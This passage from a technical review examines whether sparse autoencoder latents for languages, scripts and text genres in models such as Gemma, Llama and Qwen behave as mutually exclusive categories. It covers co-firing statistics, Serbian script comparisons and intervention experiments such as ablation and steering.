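Mutual exclusion is least reliable between latents for related languages. When Deng and colleagues ranked latents in Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents in layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15. In those layers, a group built from the top two latents for each language would list the same latent under both French and Spanish, which are supposed to be exclusive.

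Such latents are common. In Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found 503 latents specific to two or more of the 15 languages, compared with 540 specific to a single language. Latents shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers, like the single-language ones, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers.

For each pair of languages, Andrylie and colleagues divided the number of shared latents that belonged to both by the number that belonged to either. The results broadly followed language families. French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish overlapped heavily with one another, as did Russian and Bulgarian. English overlapped most with German. Chinese, Japanese and Korean overlapped moderately, which may reflect borrowed vocabulary and characters. These figures compare lists of latents and do not measure how often latents for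 two languages fire together.

A latent for several Romance languages could be a parent of the French and Spanish latents, in which case it would belong outside their mutually exclusive group. Treating it as a second French latent would make French and Spanish appear to co-fire on ordinary Spanish text, even if the latents specific to each language never fired together.

Other overlaps do not follow families, and some of them affect latents that SAE-LAPE classifies as specific to one language:

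- Turkish latent 97688, in layer 10, fires more strongly on verb endings in Romance languages than on Turkish.
- Japanese latent 32154, in layer 8, is strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words.
- Vietnamese latent 49501, in layer 5, also responds to Romanian and to place names in Eastern Europe.

These latents probably combine several properties or respond to a pattern that occurs in more than one language. If the Turkish latent fires on the same token as a Spanish one, that is a reason to remove the Turkish latent from the group, not evidence that the model treats the token as both Turkish and Spanish.

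### Whether English is an unmarked default

English behaves differently from other languages in several studies. Deng and colleagues therefore left it out of their later analyses. Andrylie and colleagues found few English latents that met their rules, and two of those in layer 15 of Llama 3.2 1B seem to divide English by style. One responds to conversation and storytelling, and the other to formal or factual writing.

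One possible reason is that English is the default and the bias alone represents it. Dorrell's theory allows this for a value that occurs on more than half of tokens. English makes up 74% of the documents used to train the Llama 3.2 1B dictionary, and the Gemma 2 dictionaries were trained mainly on English. But the theory does not cover TopK or JumpReLU, and the Llama dictionary contains some English latents.

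Andrylie and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the large amount of English training text produces narrower latents, which fire too rarely to be selected. To compare the two explanations, one could drop the minimum firing rate and measure what share of English tokens activate at least one latent that rarely fires in other languages. A high share would favour splitting over a default, and a low share would favour the reverse.

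Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, provide evidence that the model itself has an English default. They studied translation prompts in Gemma 3 4B, and their interventions, which a later section covers, indicate that a general signal for English appears at layers 15 and 16. They then took the difference between the average activations for translation into English and into another language, and measured how much of it the decoder directions of 50 selected latents could reproduce:

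| Difference | Layer | Share reproduced by 50 latents |
|---|---|---|
| English and another language | 13 | 80% |
| English and another language | 15 | 48% |
| English and another language | 16 | 54% |
| English and another language | 17 | 76% |
| Two closely related languages | 24–25 | 91–95% |

The related pairs were Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, and Russian and Ukrainian. Fifty random directions would reproduce only about 2% of a difference in this 2,560-dimensional space, so the latents capture a good deal even at layer 15. But they capture English least well at the layers where the default appears, and using 100 latents raised the share at layer 15 to only 54%. A group of language latents could therefore have clear members for Swedish and Norwegian but none for English.

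Qian and Scherrer found no latent that was exclusive to one language in the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, although Deng and colleagues had found strongly monolingual latents in that model. Qian and Scherrer looked only at the last token of each prompt, where the dictionary reconstructed the activations poorly, while Deng and colleagues averaged over whole sentences. Qian and Scherrer's result is therefore weak evidence about other token positions.

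A missing English latent also makes the "none" state ambiguous, because English prose and a line of numbers could both leave every language latent inactive. Counting all such tokens as "none" would treat English, the most common language, as no language. A probe trained to distinguish English from code and numbers can test whether the model's activations separate them.

### Measuring co-firing between languages

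Neither Deng and colleagues nor Andrylie and colleagues report how often latents for two different languages fire on the same token. Andrylie and colleagues give co-occurrence figures only for latents within the same language, covering Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. These latents often fire together, so latents for one language in one layer should count as a single member of the group.

The most useful tokens for this measurement are those that could reasonably be assigned to two languages, such as a French noun in a Spanish sentence, a borrowed word, or a word spelled the same in both. Ordinary code-switched text is not enough, because if every word clearly belongs to one language, accurate latents will exclude each other for the same reason as in a parallel corpus.

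Suppose we collect 1,000 French nouns in Spanish sentences, one per sentence. The French latent fires on 500 of them and the Spanish latent on 450. The expected counts would be:

| | Independent latents | One-of-K variable |
|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 225 | 0 |
| Exactly one fires | 500 | 950 |
| Neither fires | 275 | 50 |

Graded membership would produce a third pattern, in which both latents fire on many of the nouns and one weakens as the other strengthens. Their lift could then be 1 or higher despite this inverse relationship, so a plot of the two activations against each other is also needed.

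At these firing rates, the upper bound on the lift would fall below 0.1 if the latents never co-fired in about 135 sentences. Simultaneous bounds for all 45 pairs of ten languages would require about 300 sentences per pair. Deng and colleagues used five sentences per language, which is far too few because chance predicts only about one co-firing in five sentences.

A full measurement would have these steps:

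1. Choose latents for each language on monolingual text, and remove those that respond to a topic or to several languages.
2. Collect mixed sentences from people as well as from a language model, and label both the language of each word and that of the surrounding text.
3. Record each latent's activation and its score before the threshold on every contested word, on the same word alone, and after a neutral prefix.
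4. Calculate lift, coverage and overlap on the contested words, with intervals based on whole sentences.
5. Repeat the measurement in dictionaries with other widths and L0 values.

The scores before the threshold help to show whether the SAE's cut-off keeps the French latent silent when the Spanish one fires.

The results also depend on the SAE's training data. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent other languages weakly and may lose their rarer latents. A French latent in such an SAE could fail to fire on many French tokens, which would lower both coverage and co-firing.

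Several newer models have public dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, and Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Qian and Scherrer measured how well three sets of SAEs reconstruct activations at the last token of a prompt, using one minus the length of the error divided by the length of the activation:

| Dictionaries | Model tested | Activation function | Reconstruction score |
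|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | JumpReLU | 0.90–0.96 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 9B | TopK | 0.45–0.73 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 0.26–0.55 |

A score of 0.5 means that the error is half as long as the activation, so a missing language latent could easily be a reconstruction failure. Gemma 3 is the best starting point by this measure, and its JumpReLU dictionaries have no fixed limit on active latents. Qwen-Scope is useful for checking whether such a limit stops latents for two languages from being active together, because its dense models have dictionaries of the same width with limits of k = 50 and k = 100. Its mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, are less suitable because their two dictionaries differ in both width and k.

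## Applying the tests to latents for scripts and text genres

A latent that fires on Russian text could be tracking the language, the Cyrillic alphabet or both. Ordinary Russian text cannot separate these possibilities, because nearly all of it is in Cyrillic. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other, so Serbian text can be used to test for language and script separately. The two versions of a Serbian sentence have the same wording and meaning, and differ only in script and tokenization.

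### Serbian in two alphabets

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, took 30 Serbian sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and ran both versions of everything through five Gemma 3 models. Karne recorded which latents fired on the last token of each sentence, then compared sentences by their Jaccard index, here the number of latents that fired for both divided by the number that fired for either. Averaged over all the models, the index was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. The pattern changed with model size:

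| Sentences compared | 270 million parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different script | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, different script | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, same script | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, different script | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Changing the script altered the active latents more than paraphrasing did in the smallest model, but less in models with 4 billion or more parameters.

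The last two rows are the most relevant to script latents. If many latents responded to script, unrelated sentences in the same script would share more latents than unrelated sentences in different scripts. This happens in the smallest model but not in the largest. One dedicated latent per script would barely change these averages, so the largest model could still have a few script latents.

A second study, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and covered every layer of Gemma 3 27B. At layer 31 an average of 22.4 latents fired per sentence, which allows a rough conversion of each index into a number of shared latents:

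| What differs between the sentences | Mean Jaccard index | Shared latents, out of about 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian) | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 | 13 |
| Everything, including meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

The order was the same in two smaller Gemma models and in a dictionary 16 times wider. The overall pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B, though the figure for script alone fell to 0.48.

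Both studies probably understate the effect of script. They use only the last token, which in most sentences is a full stop and so the same in both alphabets. They could therefore miss latents that fire on Cyrillic letters.

### Which latents survive a change of script

To find latents that track meaning, Karne selected those that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically generated label named a topic. These latents usually fired on the Serbian versions too. In layer 16, they failed to fire on about 21% of the versions in either script. In layer 53, they failed on 26% of the Latin versions and 35% of the Cyrillic ones, compared with 7% of English paraphrases.

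A layer 40 latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Another, labelled "diseases and conditions", missed only the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases. Some misses reflect poor labels. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences.

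These gaps are too small to be mistaken for exclusion. If a corpus had equal amounts of Serbian in each script and covered the same topics in both, the layer 53 failure rates would give a topic latent a lift of about 0.94 with a perfect Cyrillic latent.

Verma and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found almost entirely different language latents in romanised text. For languages with non-Latin scripts, including Russian and Bulgarian, their latents for ordinary and romanised text typically had a Jaccard index below 0.3. But they compared only latents selected for being specific to a language, while Karne compared every active latent. If 19 of 22 latents stay active when the script changes, selecting for language-specific latents may favour the other three.

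The selection rule could also exaggerate the change, because a latent that fires in 99% of ordinary samples and 97% of romanised ones drops off the list. But the rule cannot be the whole explanation, because shuffling the words of each sentence under the same rule left an index often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The model also rarely encounters machine-romanised Russian, whereas Serbian readers use both alphabets. The two results are compatible if most latents fire regardless of script and the few that identify a language depend on it heavily.

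### Latin and the other scripts

A model may represent script without having a separate value for each alphabet. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) compared Hindi and Arabic sentences with their romanised forms in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe's accuracy at telling the scripts apart rose from near chance in early layers to near perfect in later ones, so later layers are a better place to look for script latents.

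Gurgurov and colleagues also averaged the Hindi and Arabic differences into a single direction. Pushing the model's activations along this direction towards Latin usually produced Latin output, even for alphabets they had not used to build it. Pushing the other way sometimes moved Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. They conclude that the direction encodes a coarse distinction between Latin and all other scripts. But averaging the differences for two scripts tends to cancel whatever is specific to either, so the model could still have a separate value for each script.

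Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in Whisper, a speech recognition model (*Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*). They learned a direction for Latin script from Serbian, and it also worked on other languages, with outputs 69% similar to the correct romanisation for Hindi and 67% for Russian. Transcribing other languages into Cyrillic mostly worked less well, and the best result was 43%, for Italian.

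A group of script latents might have members for Cyrillic, Devanagari and Arabic but none for Latin, just as a group of language latents can lack one for English. Text in Latin letters would then look like the group's "none" state.

As with languages, exclusion on ordinary words is weak evidence, because nearly every word uses only one alphabet. Numerals and full stops are more informative because they belong to neither alphabet. For example, the same Serbian sentence containing a numeral can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters. If a Cyrillic latent fires on the numeral only in the Cyrillic version, it tracks the surrounding text as well as the characters. Sentences that mix the alphabets can then show whether Latin and Cyrillic latents ever fire on the same numeral.

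### A worked diagnosis: Cyrillic and Russian

A language can also nest within a script. Russian text is almost always Cyrillic, so absorption could stop a general Cyrillic latent from firing wherever a Russian latent fires. The two would then look like mutually exclusive categories. None of these studies measures such a pair, so the following case and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a corpus of a million tokens contains 40,000 tokens of Russian and 10,000 of other languages in Cyrillic, such as Bulgarian and Serbian. A "Russian" latent fires on 36,000 of the Russian tokens, and a "Cyrillic" latent fires on 9,000 of the non-Russian Cyrillic tokens. Neither fires anywhere else. If the latents were independent, we would expect 324 co-firings, but there are none, so the upper bound on the lift is about 0.01. Within Cyrillic text, the pair has 90% coverage and no overlap. By these measures,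 it looks like an excellent two-valued variable.

Every Russian token in the corpus is also Cyrillic, so the labels already give a reason for doubt. Automatic labeling might produce "Bulgarian and Serbian text" for the first latent, which would hide this overlap.

That label could also be right. The first latent might really track a set of languages, in which case it and the Russian latent would be ordinary siblings. Four checks help to separate the two explanations:

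| Check | If the Russian latent absorbed "Cyrillic" | If the first latent tracks other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Serbian text in Latin letters | First latent stops firing | It may stop or continue |
| Find what supplies the Cyrillic direction on Russian tokens | The Russian latent | Usually a third latent |
| Ablate the Russian latent and ask which alphabet the text uses | Answers get worse | Little change |
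| Measure the pair in a Matryoshka dictionary | Lift rises towards 20 | Lift stays near 0 |

If the latent keeps firing in the first check, that would rule out a pure script latent. If it stops, the result is inconclusive, because it could still be a language latent that depends on the alphabet, as many of those in the study by Verma and colleagues seem to.

For the second check, Serbian gives a clean estimate of the Cyrillic direction, because a probe trained to distinguish the Cyrillic and Latin versions of the same sentences cannot rely on language or meaning. Suppose the Cyrillic latent adds 6 units along the probe's direction on Bulgarian tokens, and the Russian latent fires at 20 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the probe. The Russian latent then adds 20 × 0.3 = 6 units as well, enough to replace the silent Cyrillic latent. Before this check, one should confirm that the Russian latent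 does not fire on Serbian. Andrylie and colleagues' Russian latents fired on a name in Cyrillic letters inside a German sentence, so a "Russian" latent may respond partly to script.

The ablation needs the control from the earlier absorption tests, which repeats it with the Cyrillic direction removed from the Russian latent. In the last check, the target lift of 20 is 1 divided by 0.05, because 5% of tokens are in Cyrillic. A lift near zero counts against absorption only if the new dictionary has an accurate latent for Cyrillic in general, preferably at an earlier level than the Russian latent.

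### Why genres overlap

Genres are a harder case because they overlap. When Li and colleagues divided their latents into three groups instead of two, the English prose group mainly split into one for short messages and dialogue, including chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and one for long scientific papers. They recovered the code and mathematics group with all five of their co-firing measures.

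These groups show which latents tend to fire in the same 256-token blocks. Latents from different groups do not necessarily exclude each other, because the clustering puts each latent in exactly one group even if it often fires alongside members of another. Li and colleagues do not report the lift between pairs such as a latent for dialogue and one for scientific writing.

The labels in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* suggest why genre latents are unlikely to be cleanly exclusive. One pair of labels covers "legal or court-related document" and the formal, structured language typical of legal texts. Another covers discussion of a programming language and a question-and-answer format. Subject, style and format are separate properties, so a legal question on a forum can be both legal text and dialogue. A single one-of-K variable for genre could record only one of these.

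Genres also nest, since a sonnet is a poem and a court ruling is a legal text. A general poetry latent could therefore fail to activate on sonnets, like the Cyrillic latent on Russian. A text in one genre can contain a passage in another. A novel may quote a poem, and a program usually has comments in ordinary English. These comments are prose if classified by their words and code if classified by their file.

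### How the unit of counting changes the answer

The poem in the novel shows how much the unit matters. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each. One hundred are extracts from novels, and 20 of those contain a 50-token poem. Another 50 documents are entirely poetry. The poetry latent fires on every token of verse. The novel latent either pauses during a quoted poem or continues through it:

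| Behaviour of the novel latent | Lift by token | Lift by 250-token block | Lift by document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses during the poem | 0 | 0.91 | 2.9 |
| Continues through the poem | 0.20 | 0.91 | 2.9 |

Each poem fits inside one block that also contains prose. The two latents look exclusive or nearly so when compared by token, almost independent by block, and positively correlated by document. All three results are correct, but they measure co-occurrence at different scales. If the novel latent tracks the kind of document, it should stay active through the poem, so we should expect only partial exclusion even from accurate latents.

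A genre can also last for pages while its latent fires only occasionally. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that the standard SAE objective treats tokens as independent over time, so the active latents can change within a single context. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that after a latent fires, the model's activations stay aligned with the latent's decoder direction for some time. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in text stitched together from unrelated sentences. Two genre latents may therefore never fire on the same token even though the activation contains both their directions. Projecting the activations onto each decoder direction can reveal this.

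Luo and colleagues built an autoencoder that carries this information forward. Each latent has a state h that combines its previous value with its new activation a:

h(t) = λ · h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · a(t)

Training sets a separate λ for each latent. With λ near 0 the state follows the current token, and with λ near 1 it changes slowly. Most latents were fast. Luo and colleagues then joined passages on different academic subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. Probes using the slowest latents, those with the highest λ, worked nearly as well as probes using latents selected with subject labels. Although genre is different from subject, slow latents are a sensible place to look for both.

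Co-firing should be counted on the activations a, not on the states h. At λ = 0.99, a state takes about 229 tokens to fall to a tenth of its value, so counting on h would make a code latent and a prose latent appear to co-fire long after a program had ended.

The slower latents also fire unusually often on punctuation and conjunctions. Suppose two genre latents fire only on punctuation, which makes up an eighth of tokens, and their lift on those tokens is 0.1. Their lift over all tokens is then 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which hides most of the exclusion. Choosing punctuation as the domain before counting avoids this.

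*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level variables stay constant throughout a sequence, and trains a preselected part of the dictionary to behave similarly on nearby tokens. The assumption fails where a novel switches from prose to verse. Latents from such a dictionary might fire together near the switch because training smoothed their activations, so one should repeat the count with a standard SAE.

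### Clusters for languages, scripts and code

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues come closest to finding languages, scripts and genres in a single analysis. They fed GPT-2 Small about 79,000 tokens of text generated from templates in 13 registers, including Python, Bash commands, JSON, social media posts, email headers and passages in Spanish, French, German and Japanese. The token graphs produced clusters tied to languages and scripts, plus two in which about a third of the top tokens were Python keywords, operators or brackets. When they repeated the analysis on generated Python code, the clusters stayed largely the same.

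The evidence for language and script families comes from looking at example graphs. The purity score uses only broad character types, so it cannot separate French from German. Symbols were the most common label in nine of the ten clusters, and letters made up just over half of the tenth.

The clusters also provide no evidence of exclusion, because the method builds each latent's graph from that latent's own contexts and never counts how often two latents fire on the same token. Two latents for brackets could be in the same cluster whether they always fire together or never do.

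Counting how often two latents fire together in the same text would also be weak evidence of whether they exclude each other. In 79,000 tokens, a count of zero lowers the upper bound on lift to 0.1 only if both latents fire on about 2% of tokens, and the study included latents that fire on as few as 0.1%. Templates that use a single register also leave out passages such as a poem in a novel, where two genre latents would be more likely to fire together.

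## Intervening on the model to see whether it uses the categories as alternatives

If a French latent and a Japanese latent never fire together on any text, there could be two explanations. The model may represent French and Japanese as alternative values of a single variable, so that a strong French signal suppresses a Japanese one. Or the two may be separate features that have no effect on each other, and don't fire together only because people rarely write in both languages at once.

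To illustrate the difference with a toy model, let z_F and z_J be the strengths of the two features at one layer, and g_F and g_J their strengths at a later layer.

separate: g_F = z_F and g_J = z_J

competing: g_F = max(0, z_F − z_J) and g_J = max(0, z_J − z_F)

On French text, with strengths (10, 0), both versions give (10, 0), and on Japanese text both give (0, 10). More text of this kind cannot distinguish the two versions, so one has to change the activations while the model runs to create combinations that do not occur in the text.

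### Four interventions and their predictions

| Intervention on French text | Strengths (French, Japanese) | Later strengths if separate | Later strengths if competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Remove French | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Add Japanese as well | (10, 8) | (10, 8) | (2, 0) |
| Swap French for Japanese | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Raise Japanese step by step and watch French | (10, 0 to 20) | French stays at 10 | French falls to 0, then Japanese appears |

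On text with evidence for only one language, removing or swapping latents gives the same results whether the features are separate or competing, but it still shows whether the model uses the latents at all. Removal can distinguish the two hypotheses when the text also has some evidence for a second language. For example, if French starts with a strength of 10 and Japanese with 2, separate features give a later Japanese strength of 2 whether or not French is removed, while competing features give 0 before French is removed and 2 afterwards.

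Competition in a real model could be weaker than in the toy model, or could end before the layer where one intervenes. If an early layer sets the language and later layers only use the result, adding Japanese after that point would not suppress French, even though the model has a one-of-K variable. The test therefore has to cover several layers.

The probability of French words can also fall without any competition between the languages. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so anything that makes Japanese words more likely lowers the total for the other tokens. Suppose a French word has a probability of 60%, a Japanese word 10% and a numeral 30%. Raising the Japanese word's raw score by 2 cuts the French word to 37% and the numeral to 18%, which is the same proportion for both. Competition between the languages should lower the French word relative to the numeral.

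Most language models also rescale activations before each layer's computations. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 75 to an activation of length 100 gives a length of 125, so rescaling leaves the original activation at 80% of the size it would otherwise have. Adding a random vector of length 75 instead controls for this effect.

The added vector also carries forward to later layers, where it can directly lower a French latent's score if that latent's encoder direction has a negative dot product with the vector. One can calculate this direct contribution and subtract it, which leaves the change due to what the model computed in between.

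### Removing the latents for one language

Deng and colleagues, whose ranking of language latents an earlier section described, removed the top two latents for each language and measured the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token less well. They did this by directional ablation, which subtracts the part of the activation x that lies along a decoder direction d of length one:

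x′ = x − (d · x)d

The loss rose much more on text in the target language than on other text, though the size of the effect varied greatly between layers. The model therefore depends on these directions when it processes the language, as both hypotheses predict. A test for competition would also have to check whether other languages gained probability relative to language-neutral tokens.

Directional ablation of a latent also removes what other latents contribute along its direction. If a Spanish latent fires at 10 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a French latent's direction, ablating the French direction removes the 3 units that the Spanish latent contributes along it. This could explain some of the damage to Spanish after ablating French latents. Deng and colleagues point to another cause, which is that French and Spanish share a top latent in several layers.

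In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French latents together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. One explanation is that each French latent can partly stand in for the other. A removal test should take out all the latents for a language together, because the model could still represent the language after losing only one.

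### Stopping unwanted switches into Chinese

Models sometimes switch to a language the user didn't ask for. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) collected such responses from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, using questions in six languages whose answers should contain no Chinese. Switching was most common for questions in Thai and Arabic. A Chinese latent's score, measured before the threshold is applied, rose over the tokens leading up to the switch. *Qwen-Scope* reports the same pattern.

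They then subtracted a multiple λ of the Chinese latent's decoder direction at the model's final layer, on the token just before the switch. The larger λ was, the fewer responses switched. Subtracting an English latent's direction made little difference, so the effect depends on which language's direction they subtract.

If English and Chinese competed, removing English might have made switches to Chinese more common. The null result is only weak evidence against competition, because English was removed at the final layer, which left no later layers where the two could compete. English was also the wrong language to remove when the response was in Thai or Arabic.

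Subtracting a fixed amount can also do more than remove the latent's contribution. If the Chinese latent contributes 5 units and λ is 20, the activation ends up at −15. *SASFT* reports that only large subtractions worked well, and suggests that earlier layers had already passed on the Chinese signal by other routes.

The paper's main method fine-tunes the model with an added penalty whenever a latent for the unwanted language scores above its usual average on text in another language. In Gemma 2 2B, with the larger training set, this cut the share of responses with unwanted Korean from 3.45% under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.73%. Penalizing the probabilities of Korean tokens directly reduced it only to 1.18%. Unwanted Chinese fell less, from 0.74% to 0.42%.

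Training the model to raise the latents of the correct language worked less well than training it to lower those of the wrong one. If the latents competed strongly, raising one language's latents should push the others down. But training can change the model in many ways, so this difference is only weak evidence that the suppression is incomplete.

*Qwen-Scope* reports one example each of two interventions on Qwen3 models. In the first, the model's answer to an English prompt contained Chinese text, and suppressing a highly active Chinese latent removed that text. In the second, the model was continuing a story in modern Chinese, and activating a latent for classical Chinese moved the continuation towards a classical style. The second intervention adds one category to a text that already belongs to another, but *Qwen-Scope* reports only the change in the text. The activations of latents for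 modern Chinese would help show whether the two categories compete.

### Swapping one language for another

Deng and colleagues came closest to a successful swap when they made models continue a text in a different language. They took the difference between a model's average activations in the two languages and added it to the activations as a steering vector. Their improved version adds the vector only at tokens where the top two latents for the original language are active.

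They compared gated steering in three consecutive layers with ungated steering in one, for nine languages in each of three models. Gated steering succeeded more often in 21 of the 27 comparisons, with success rates of 72 to 97%, against 76 to 95% for ungated steering. It also did less damage to the model's predictions on other languages in 25 of the 27.

The steering vector, which contains every average difference between the two languages, produced the swap. The latents determined only where to apply it. These results show that steering can change a model's output language and that language latents mark suitable tokens for steering. They do not show whether exchanging a French latent for a Japanese one would be enough to change the language.

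### When the model settles on a language

Qian and Scherrer exchanged both whole activations and latents, and their results also suggest which layers to test. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. If the output changed language, the copied activation carried a language signal. If a translation into the same language improved, the activation carried content.

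To separate the two signals, they repeated the experiment with activations that could not carry the sentence's content: one from a different sentence, an average over many sentences, and a steering vector made from the difference between the averages. In Gemma 3 4B, all three switched the output to English as effectively as the matching activation did at layers 15 and 16. Between 68 and 94% of outputs were in English, depending on the language pair.

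Content arrived one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying the matching activation gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while an activation from a different question stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. For most targets other than English, the copied activation did not begin to change the output language until layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in two other models:

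| Model | Number of layers | English signal | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The stages were less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13. Language is thus set in two steps, with English available before the content and the specific target language only well after it. This looks more like a default that later layers override than a choice among K equal values. If English and French compete in Gemma, layers 16 to 24 are a sensible place to look for that competition.

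The two researchers then tried to produce the same switches with latents. At each layer they chose three to seven hand-checked latents, and removed those for the original language, added those for the new one, or did both. In cases where using whole activations switched 76 to 97% of outputs to English, all three latent interventions left the English share at its usual 0 to 5%. Using up to 100 latents, a different dictionary width or four times the steering strength did not help.

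The latents clearly failed to control the output language, but this is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the languages as alternatives. The dictionary's latents captured the difference between English and other languages less well at layers 15 and 16 than at layers 13 and 17, so they may have lacked much of what the model uses. The latents for closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, captured the difference between them well but did not switch the output either. For these languages, however, even using the whole activation switched only 6 to 7% of outputs, compared with 0 to 3% without intervention, so there was almost no effect for the latents to reproduce.

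The dictionary helped separate language from content. When Qian and Scherrer subtracted sentence-specific latents from the copied activation at layer 16, the switch to English survived or became more common. In one language pair, it rose from 39% to 84% of outputs. Subtracting an equal amount from randomly chosen active latents made the switch less common in most pairs. From layer 17 onward, removing the sentence-specific latents damaged the translations, as expected if they carry content by then.

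These failures need not conflict with the success in *SASFT*. A small intervention may be enough to keep a response in its own language when it is about to switch to Chinese by mistake, whereas the translation prompts explicitly named a target language that the intervention had to override.

### The interventions that remain

| Study | Remove the active member | Add a second | Swap | Raise one and watch the others |
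|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, ablation and steering | Yes | No | With a steering vector | No |
| *SASFT* | Yes, at the final layer | No | No | No |
| *Qwen-Scope* | One example | One example | No | No |
| Qian and Scherrer | Yes | Yes | With latents and with whole activations | No |

Raising one language latent and recording the others in later layers would best separate the two hypotheses, but none of these studies does this. Adding a second member would also separate them, but Qian and Scherrer measured only the output's language and quality, so we do not know whether the original language's latents stayed active.

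The missing experiment could be run mostly with existing tools. One would run French text through a model with dictionaries at every layer, add the Japanese decoder direction at increasing strengths at one layer, and record the French latents at each later layer. As a control, one would repeat the run with the direction of a latent for questions, which can occur with French, to measure how much adding a compatible feature weakens the French latents. If the Japanese direction lowers them much more than the control does, and more than the added vector's direct contribution explains, the model itself is suppressing French. If both directions have the same small effect, the features are probably separate at those layers.

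### Interventions outside the model's normal range

The more strictly two latents exclude each other, the more unusual an activation containing both will be. The model was not trained on tokens that are both fully French and fully Japanese, so its response to one may be weak evidence of how it handles either language. If the French latents stop firing, the model may be suppressing them, or its whole computation may have broken down.

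When Deng and colleagues applied their ungated steering vector in two or three layers instead of one, it became less effective at making the model misidentify a text's language. They suggest this is because repeated changes push activations out of their normal distribution.

The size of the push matters. For a push of strength s along a direction, the change in the model's outputs is roughly

change = s·u + s²·v

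The vector u is the direction's specific effect, and it reverses when we push the opposite way. The vector v is the same both ways, as we would expect from general disruption. Small pushes mostly show u, but large ones can mostly show v, so an effect that doubles when the strength doubles is easier to trust than one that appears only at high strengths.

Interventions should keep each latent within the range it reaches on real text. Text where both members are plausible, such as the French nouns in Spanish sentences from the earlier section, is a better setting than pure French. The model has encountered such mixed text, so raising the Spanish latent there departs less from normal.

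Copying a whole activation from another run avoids impossible combinations within that activation, but the copied activation can still conflict with the rest of the prompt. In the translation experiments, all the other tokens still indicated the original target language, and later layers could use that information. Qian and Scherrer therefore warn that a failed intervention at the last token does not show that the signal is absent from the model.

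### Opposed pairs and signed latents

The distinction between specific effects and disruption also explains a surprising result about latents that point in opposite directions. Wieciech and colleagues took 146 signed latents, which can be positive or negative, and pushed each one in both directions at strengths it reached on real text. They recorded how each push changed the log-probability of every possible next token. To score a latent, they correlated the changes from its strongest positive push with those from its strongest negative push, then reversed the sign of the correlation. A score of 1 means the two pushes had exactly opposite effects, and −1 means they had the same effect.

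| What they pushed | Score |
|---|---|
| Signed latents in the new design | 0.83 on average |
| Signed latents in AbsTopK | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random directions, both ways | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| Nearly opposite pairs of non-negative latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The results varied, and one set of signed latents in SmolLM3-3B averaged only 0.52. Still, the positive and negative directions of a signed latent generally changed the output in opposite ways, while the two latents of an opposed pair changed it in similar ways, much as random directions did.

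In this test, opposed pairs, which have a lift near zero and a decoder cosine near −1, did not behave like the two ends of one axis. Before treating the latents in such a pair as two values of one variable, one should intervene on each separately and check that the effects are opposite.

A signed latent that passes this test may not represent two alternatives either, because its two sides can have opposite effects on the output without being opposite concepts. The judges in the same study almost never found that the two sides were opposite concepts.

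### What the shape of a category can add

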